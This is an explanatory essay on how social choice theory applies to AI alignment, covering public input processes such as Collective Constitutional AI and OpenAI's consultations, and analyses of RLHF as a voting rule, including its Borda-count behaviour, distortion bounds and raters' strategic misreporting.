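Someone who rejects moral truth can still defend majority rule with a theorem by the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, which Prasad classes as the utilitarian argument. Suppose that on each yes-or-no question every voter is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the others, and that getting one's way is always worth the same. Majority rule then gives the average voter the best chance of getting their way. With five voters, the chances are:

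| Rule | An average voter gets their way |
| --- | --- |
| Three of five votes decide | 69% |
| A change needs four votes | 63% |
| One voter is a dictator | 60% |
| A change needs all five votes | 53% |

The dictator always wins and the other four win half the time, which averages 60%.

Real groups often violate both assumptions. In a group of five, three people might mildly enjoy a chatbot that tells jokes about disabled people, while the other two are disabled and would find it humiliating. Majority rule would satisfy more people but probably do more harm than good. A permanent minority also has less than an even chance of being on the winning side. Dong and colleagues' veto would help in both cases.

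### Two ways to use people's views

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes two approaches that draw on social choice. In the "aggregationist" approach, an AI continuously collects people's preferences or moral views and combines them to make decisions. In the "democratic" approach, people arrive at principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, and the AI then follows those principles. The averaged model of Moral Machine's visitors fits the aggregationist approach, and Prasad's framework fits the democratic one.

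Gabriel sees formidable obstacles to continuously aggregating preferences. Preferences are inconsistent and change with how someone describes the choice, and maximising their satisfaction ignores how benefits are shared. He concedes that Arrow's theorem also applies to voting on principles, but he thinks voting can give the result legitimacy because people have actively endorsed the principles, not just been told that they are justified. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else of it, and building it into a powerful AI would impose it on them.

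If public opinion turned against some group during a panic, an AI that tracked opinion would turn against it too, while one bound by principles would keep to them until the next vote. This stability also makes old mistakes last longer, and Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. Principles also have to be interpreted. He notes that people may all endorse "fairness" while disagreeing about whether it concerns only procedures or also who ends up better off.

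### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tested letting the public choose an AI model's principles. Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a "constitution", a written list of principles used to judge the model's answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers replaced this list with one from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

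Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records that participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform on which people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants could add their own after voting on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

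This resembles approval voting, except that a statement's score depended on its support in each of two groups. An algorithm sorted participants into the groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. If one group has 80% of the participants, a statement with 95% support in that group and 60% in the other has 88% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and ranks higher. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with unanimous support in one group still needed about 72% support in the other.

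The rule protects a minority only if the algorithm identifies it as a group. A minority that makes up 5% of each group could oppose a statement unanimously and barely affect its score. The researchers, not the participants, chose the cut-off. They set it to produce 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, partly so that the training would work. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful".

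About half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, for example for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
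| School mathematics, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which come from people's choices between pairs of models. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. That difference means raters would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and religion.

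The public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. An AI that continuously averaged people's opinions would not have given them the impartiality they asked for, which supports Gabriel's distinction.

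The trial shows that public principles can change a model's behaviour without much loss of ability. It does not show that the model does what the public voted for, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. The high level of agreement may also hide disagreement, since almost everyone can accept "respectful" but people may differ on whether a blunt answer is respectful.

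### OpenAI's consultations

Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an earlier exercise, in June 2023, in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public which AI risks mattered most, with OpenAI as a "committed audience". Participants compared statements two at a time and could add their own. The results show which concerns people rank highest, but not which rules they would accept.

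OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

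The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 interprets the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, but nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

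So this was a consultation rather than a vote. OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions. By contrast, in Prasad's framework, as Gabriel describes it, the most fundamental rules have the strongest public endorsement. OpenAI had a reason for caution, since its participants judged single answers and did not consider wider risks such as mass political manipulation. But that is as much a reason to ask people about those risks as to discount their views.

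In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to find out why people preferred certain answers. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could add their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to point out patriarchal power.

The researchers score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at +5 has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion seen only by the participant who wrote it, and rated at +10, also has a weight of 10. The published data also include a shorter list of at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which Hitzig and colleagues say often reflects the dominant views in the group.

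In a test on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, a given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs.

### Measuring the trials against Prasad's conditions

By the standards of the jury theorem, a thousand people are plenty. If 1,001 independent voters are each right only 55% of the time, their majority is right 99.9% of the time. Recruiting more voters would do little for accuracy, though it might make the result more legitimate. Accuracy depends more on how well the trials met the theorem's other conditions.

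Honesty was probably the easiest to get, because one participant among a thousand has little influence, doesn't know how the rest will vote, and so has little reason to lie. Carelessness was a bigger problem, and both teams had to discard useless contributions such as "+1".

The trials differed more in how far they encouraged altruism. Anthropic's participants chose rules for a chatbot that others would use, which at least gave them a reason to think about everybody. OpenAI asked people to rank answers by their own preference. Such rankings fit the Rae–Taylor argument, which is about satisfying people's preferences, better than the jury theorem, which requires people to judge what is right.

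Neither trial did much to inform its participants. People could pass Anthropic's screening just by having read a news article about AI. Participants in both trials worked separately, as Condorcet wanted, but they responded to material that the researchers had selected. OpenAI supplied all the prompts in its trial, and a misleading one could bias everyone who saw it in the same direction.

Giving people time to learn and talk would improve their knowledge but make their votes less independent. If 99 people who are each right 60% of the time vote separately, their majority is right 98% of the time. If discussion raises everyone to 70% but leaves them in eleven factions of nine that each vote as a bloc, the figure falls to 92%. With less conformity, discussion would make the majority more accurate than separate voting does. Prasad treats whether discussion helps as an open research question,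 noting evidence that deliberation improves group decisions and evidence that it can produce a mob.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore favours deliberation. Her *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments. The companies' own recent work has been less ambitious. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes, but these answers do not determine which rules an AI should follow. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance around five core values. LawAI commentary describes such documents as mostly the work of company employees, with some outside consultation.

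## Training on human feedback as a voting rule

Noothigattu, Freedman and their colleagues had to build their own systems for combining people's moral views, but after 2022 researchers could study systems that AI companies were already running. According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF had become the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their language models more capable and controllable. RLHF turns the choices of many raters into one score for each response, so every developer who uses it applies an aggregation rule, often without having chosen one.

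The literature grew quickly once people noticed this. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) lists nine independent papers linking social choice to RLHF that appeared while it was in progress, from September 2023 to May 2024.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A developer first has a language model write several responses to each of many prompts, and raters choose between two responses at a time. Next, a program fits a reward model, which gives each response y a number r(y). It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney study, with r as the logarithm of the scores used there:

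P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If the rewards are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring y. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The program looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely, which means minimising the sum of

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

over all comparisons. The formula treats raters as if they shared the same values and differed only by random noise.

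Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model give high-reward responses more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(s·r), where r is the response's reward and s is a number the developer sets, which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

### Why the fitted reward ranks as Borda does

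Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that rewards fitted this way rank responses as the Borda count does. They assumed that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that each response can have any reward.

Let p(a, c) be the share of raters who prefer response a to response c, and let σ(t) stand for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the best-fitting rewards, a small change to r(a) cannot improve the fit. Calculus turns this into a condition for each response a:

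sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum of p(a, c), over all other responses c.

The left side adds up the vote shares the model predicts for a against each rival, and the right side adds up the actual shares. The right side is also a's average Borda score, because a rater who ranks a above two other responses gives it two points.

We can add ½ to both sides, as if a were also compared with itself. The left side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c, including a. This function is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

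Much of this was already known. Halpern and colleagues trace the balancing condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and the Borda result to a 2009 paper on voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the Borda result to RLHF.

For example, suppose a user asks about a risky hobby. Response A answers directly, B refuses and gives reasons, and C refuses curtly. If 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 in head-to-head votes. But the Borda scores are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C, so B gets the highest reward. If we set C's reward at 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's is about 1.55.

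| | Raters who prefer it | Share the fitted model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong shares for all three pairs and the wrong winner for the first. Only the totals are right. A's two predicted shares, for example, add up to 1.2. How much these errors matter depends on the last step of training. With s = 1, that step multiplies the chance of B relative to A by about 1.4, and with s = 10 by about 21.

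### Whether B should win

Most raters like A best, so A would win a vote against either refusal. If the raters had never seen C, A would also have had a higher reward than B. Voting theorists call C a clone of B because every rater who prefers A to one also prefers A to the other. Conitzer and colleagues point out that clones badly affect the Borda count, and that a chatbot's possible responses often include near-duplicates.

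The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. Those raters prefer even a curt refusal to a direct answer, which suggests that they strongly dislike A. But this is good evidence only if C is substantially different from B. If C were B with a spelling mistake, everyone might still rank it immediately below B, and we would learn nothing about how much anybody dislikes A. The Borda count treats both cases alike. Halpern and colleagues say it tends to favour broad acceptability, and report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

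The mix of responses in the data also affects the rewards. Suppose the raters see three wordings each of A and B but only one of C, and are evenly split between wordings of the same response. A then gets a higher reward than B. Adding two more wordings of C puts B ahead of A, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. The developer still has to decide which responses count as close.

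According to the same survey, many developers regard disagreement among raters as noise, so they replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. This changes the aggregation rule to Copeland's, which counts head-to-head wins, and A comes first. This preprocessing step therefore determines whether the chatbot answers the question.

### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues are most concerned about "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model does not see. They imagine a chatbot that gives college application advice, mostly to students from richer families. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

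Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility by reading about the grants and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2, but the vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants. If the poorer students gained only two units each, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but the vote would be the same. No method could distinguish these cases using only the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if, roughly, the hidden context causes the same pattern of variation for every response. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because the grants matter far more to some students than anything else the chatbot might mention.

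They then tested reward models on real data from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Data used to train the reward model | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
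| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With cautious scoring, the model estimates a range of possible scores for each response and uses one near the bottom. This penalises responses on which the two kinds of rater disagree. It roughly halved the failures but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The experiment shows that pooling two standards can make a reward model easier to fool, but the Borda count may not be the cause, since another way of pooling them might have done the same. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

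### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied two impossibility theorems to RLHF. From Arrow's theorem, Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets a group of raters train an AI democratically. This is true in the sense that every rule violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. RLHF, like the Borda count, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as C's effect on the contest between A and B shows.

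Sen's theorem is about private matters that each person should decide alone. Mishra illustrates it with two raters and three statements about a political party, but the rankings in that example do not conflict. In a version where they do, statement 1 is that the party is fascist, statement 2 is that it is not, and statement 3 is neutral. The first rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the right to decide between 1 and 3. The second ranks them 1, 2, 3 and has the right to decide between 2 and 3. Respecting both rights puts 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, but both raters prefer 1 to 2, so the result is a cycle.

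Mishra concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The theorem supports this only if everyone must get the same output. A chatbot can avoid certain stereotypes for one user without changing what it tells another, and Mishra himself recommends building models for particular groups and tasks. Mishra also wants developers to publish their voting rules, which OpenAI did not do in 2023. Publishing them seems sensible, because replacing split votes with majority choices can change which response wins.

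### When the reward contradicts every rater

The Borda count never ranks an option below one that everybody likes less. But the proof that RLHF follows the Borda count assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. Real reward models must also score responses that no rater has seen, so they calculate rewards from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, a weighted sum of fixed features, and found that such a model can rank one response above another that every rater prefers.

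This example is adapted from their proof. Response X has a detail score of 2 and a warmth score of 1, Y has 1 for both, and Z has 0 for both. Sixty percent of raters rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Z, Y, X. The rewards fit these votes best when they are evenly spaced. Weighting detail alone spaces them evenly, so detail gets a weight of about 0.27 and warmth gets zero.

We can now add a near-copy of each response that is slightly less detailed, and make Z's copy slightly warmer too. Everyone prefers Z's copy to Z, because the 60% care much more about warmth than about detail, and the 40% dislike detail. But if the differences are small enough, the fitted weights hardly change, and the reward model ranks Z above Z's copy.

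Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar methods, even if every rater gives a complete ranking. These methods can also fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some set of weights would produce it. Training on the majority's choice for each pair, instead of on individual choices, solves the second problem, but the reward can still contradict a unanimous preference.

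Ge and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both failures. It gives first place to the response with the most head-to-head wins, choosing only from responses that some set of weights can put first. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. It excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. A computer can apply the rule reasonably quickly, but they say they aimed to understand existing methods, not to outperform them.

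Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, but according to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) showed that richer models can also contradict unanimous preferences. It is less clear how often this happens. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) introduces a practical algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than a Bradley–Terry model on both invented and real preference data, but it still uses weighted sums. Ranking a response above one that everybody likes slightly more is also a fairly mild mistake if the two are nearly identical, as in the example.

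### How far average welfare can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether these training methods at least satisfy users on average. They measured each method's "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

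They assume that each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The chance of choosing y over z is σ(β × (utility of y − utility of z)), so a high β means raters nearly always choose what they prefer. Some randomness is useful, because people who hardly care choose almost at random and their votes largely cancel out. As in the voting system for self-driving cars, this treats hesitation as a sign of caring little.

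But the votes still measure how strongly people feel only imperfectly. Suppose β is 5 and 30% of people get a utility of 1 from response X and 0 from Y, while the other 70% get 0.2 from Y and 0 from X. X receives 0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269, or about 49% of the votes. Y wins narrowly, although its average utility is 0.14 and X's is 0.30.

The main results, for large β and unlimited data, are these:

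| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the original model | Distortion with a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no bound |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

RLHF has no worst-case bound if the two responses in a pair are not chosen independently. The results also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

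Nash learning is based on a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which can be described as a game. Two players each pick a response, possibly at random, and each player's score is the margin by which raters prefer that player's response. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability of being picked, chosen so that no opponent can beat the lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so it would pick the direct answer A about the risky hobby. With Condorcet's cycle of three voters, it gives each option a one-third chance. Nash learning trains a language model to play this game against versions of itself.

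These bounds are a good argument for Nash learning if we care about the worst case. They do not measure how much welfare RLHF loses in practice, and in 2026 Oko and colleagues defended RLHF in a paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Nash learning also relies on inconsistent answers to detect how strongly raters feel. If the raters who judged A, B and C always answer consistently, it will choose A even if the 40% detest it.

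Asking each rater more than one question may help more than changing the method. Suppose half of all raters always choose X over Y and the other half always choose Y. The votes split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. But if raters answer twice, those with firm views give the same answer each time, while indifferent raters often switch. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed. Developers must then record which rater gave each answer, information that ordinary reward fitting ignores.

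### Raters who misreport

Raters can manipulate the fitted reward just as voters can manipulate a Borda count. If slightly more than a third of the raters who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 1.2 and A wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who try to steer the final model. It shows that with one existing method, designed for raters with diverse preferences, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, really cares about.

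They also prove that if a method prevents manipulation entirely, so that no rater can ever gain by misreporting, then with k raters it may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare. With a hundred raters, that is 1%. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Welfare can then be low because the other 99 raters may want the opposite of what that rater wants, or because everyone may dislike both options.

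Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim only for approximate honesty. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and uses pessimistic estimates where data are scarce. Under an assumption about which combinations of features the AI can produce, raters have little to gain by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. However, the method needs a lot of data. When the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error bound from growing. As Feffer and colleagues found, medians also let a united majority decide the weight of every feature.

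It is hard to know how much manipulation to expect. Paid raters see isolated pairs of responses, do not know how others have answered and may not care what the model does. An organised group has more reason to manipulate the results, especially if a company learns from feedback that anyone can submit. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. By reporting 0, the first rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

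### Choosing the voting rule openly

In a 2024 paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues proposed that developers deliberately choose how to combine raters' judgments. In one version, a jury of several raters ranks the same responses, a voting rule chosen in advance combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer uses it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of everyone the AI affects, and then combines them.

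The most radical version drops the final stage of training. Whenever a user sends a prompt, the system generates many responses and simulated raters elect one. The raters could also elect several, which the system would merge into a list of typical answers, and this might suit controversial questions better.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss the worry that diverse raters will make an AI inconsistent. Most raters might judge an answer safe, and most might judge it helpful, yet most might also think it is not both, much as the moderators' votes on "Napalm Girl" contradicted their votes on the reasons. Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theorists have studied such contradictions for years and have methods for finding the consistent judgement closest to what people said.

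Cost is a more practical objection. A budget for 90,000 rankings covers only 10,000 prompts if a jury of nine judges each one, compared with 90,000 if each prompt has a single rater. A reward model trained on fewer prompts may handle new ones less well. Simulated raters are cheaper but may misrepresent people whose views are unusual for their age or country.

Ge and colleagues' theorem implies that even if a jury's voting rule respects every unanimous preference, a reward model that learns from the jury's rankings could still violate some of them. Halpern and colleagues add that even a reward model with good properties may not produce a language model that has them. Voting on the responses to each prompt avoids both problems but requires running many models for every answer. Alamdari and colleagues' policy aggregation, which votes on an AI's whole pattern of behaviour, also avoids fitting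 a shared reward, but it requires each person's own reward function.

People who disagree could also have separate AI systems, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. Conitzer and colleagues warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, and that a government may need one system for all its citizens.

### What the new work took from the old

The main questions in Conitzer and colleagues' 2024 paper match Seth Baum's three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, but the paper cites neither Baum nor Prasad. Its simulated votes closely resemble the learned models used to allocate donated food in Pittsburgh. Yet Conitzer and colleagues compare them to language-model research from 2022 and 2023, and cite Noothigattu and colleagues' 2018 paper only as an example of how to recruit raters. They do credit Greene and colleagues when they suggest treating ethical principles as voters,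 which is much like the "dummy agent" that Greene and colleagues proposed in 2016.

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite none of the papers from the 2016 to 2018 revival. They came to social choice by working out what a standard training method does. Mishra cites the Moral Machine voting system as a forerunner. Procaccia is the clearest link to the revival. He worked on the Moral Machine system, co-wrote a 2020 paper with Noothigattu and Dominik Peters on learning from pairwise comparisons, and then joined Ge and colleagues on a paper that builds on the 2020 one. Ge and colleagues also cite the car and food systems as precedents for fitting a model to each voter and then applying a voting rule.

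By June 2026, Halpern and colleagues, again including Procaccia, were citing Baum, Prasad and the 2017 paper by Conitzer's team in a survey. Its 145 references do not include Greene and colleagues' work on ethical constraints or Critch and Russell's work on a bargain between principals with different beliefs. The survey is about learning from feedback, so research on other topics may still use those ideas.

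Standard RLHF also lacks a useful feature of the 2018 car system, which fitted a separate model to each person before averaging. RLHF pools everyone's choices from the start, as Freedman and colleagues did with people's choices between kidney patients. Their respondents compared every pair of patient types equally often, so the Borda result also applies to the scores in that study.

Some researchers have recently returned to keeping different views separate. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters. For the question about the risky hobby, one model, weighted 60%, could rank the responses A, B, C, and another, weighted 40%, could rank them B, C, A. A chatbot could then offer both A and B, or choose between them at random in those proportions. That would preserve the disagreement, but a user asking whether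 the hobby is safe may not want the answer to depend on chance.
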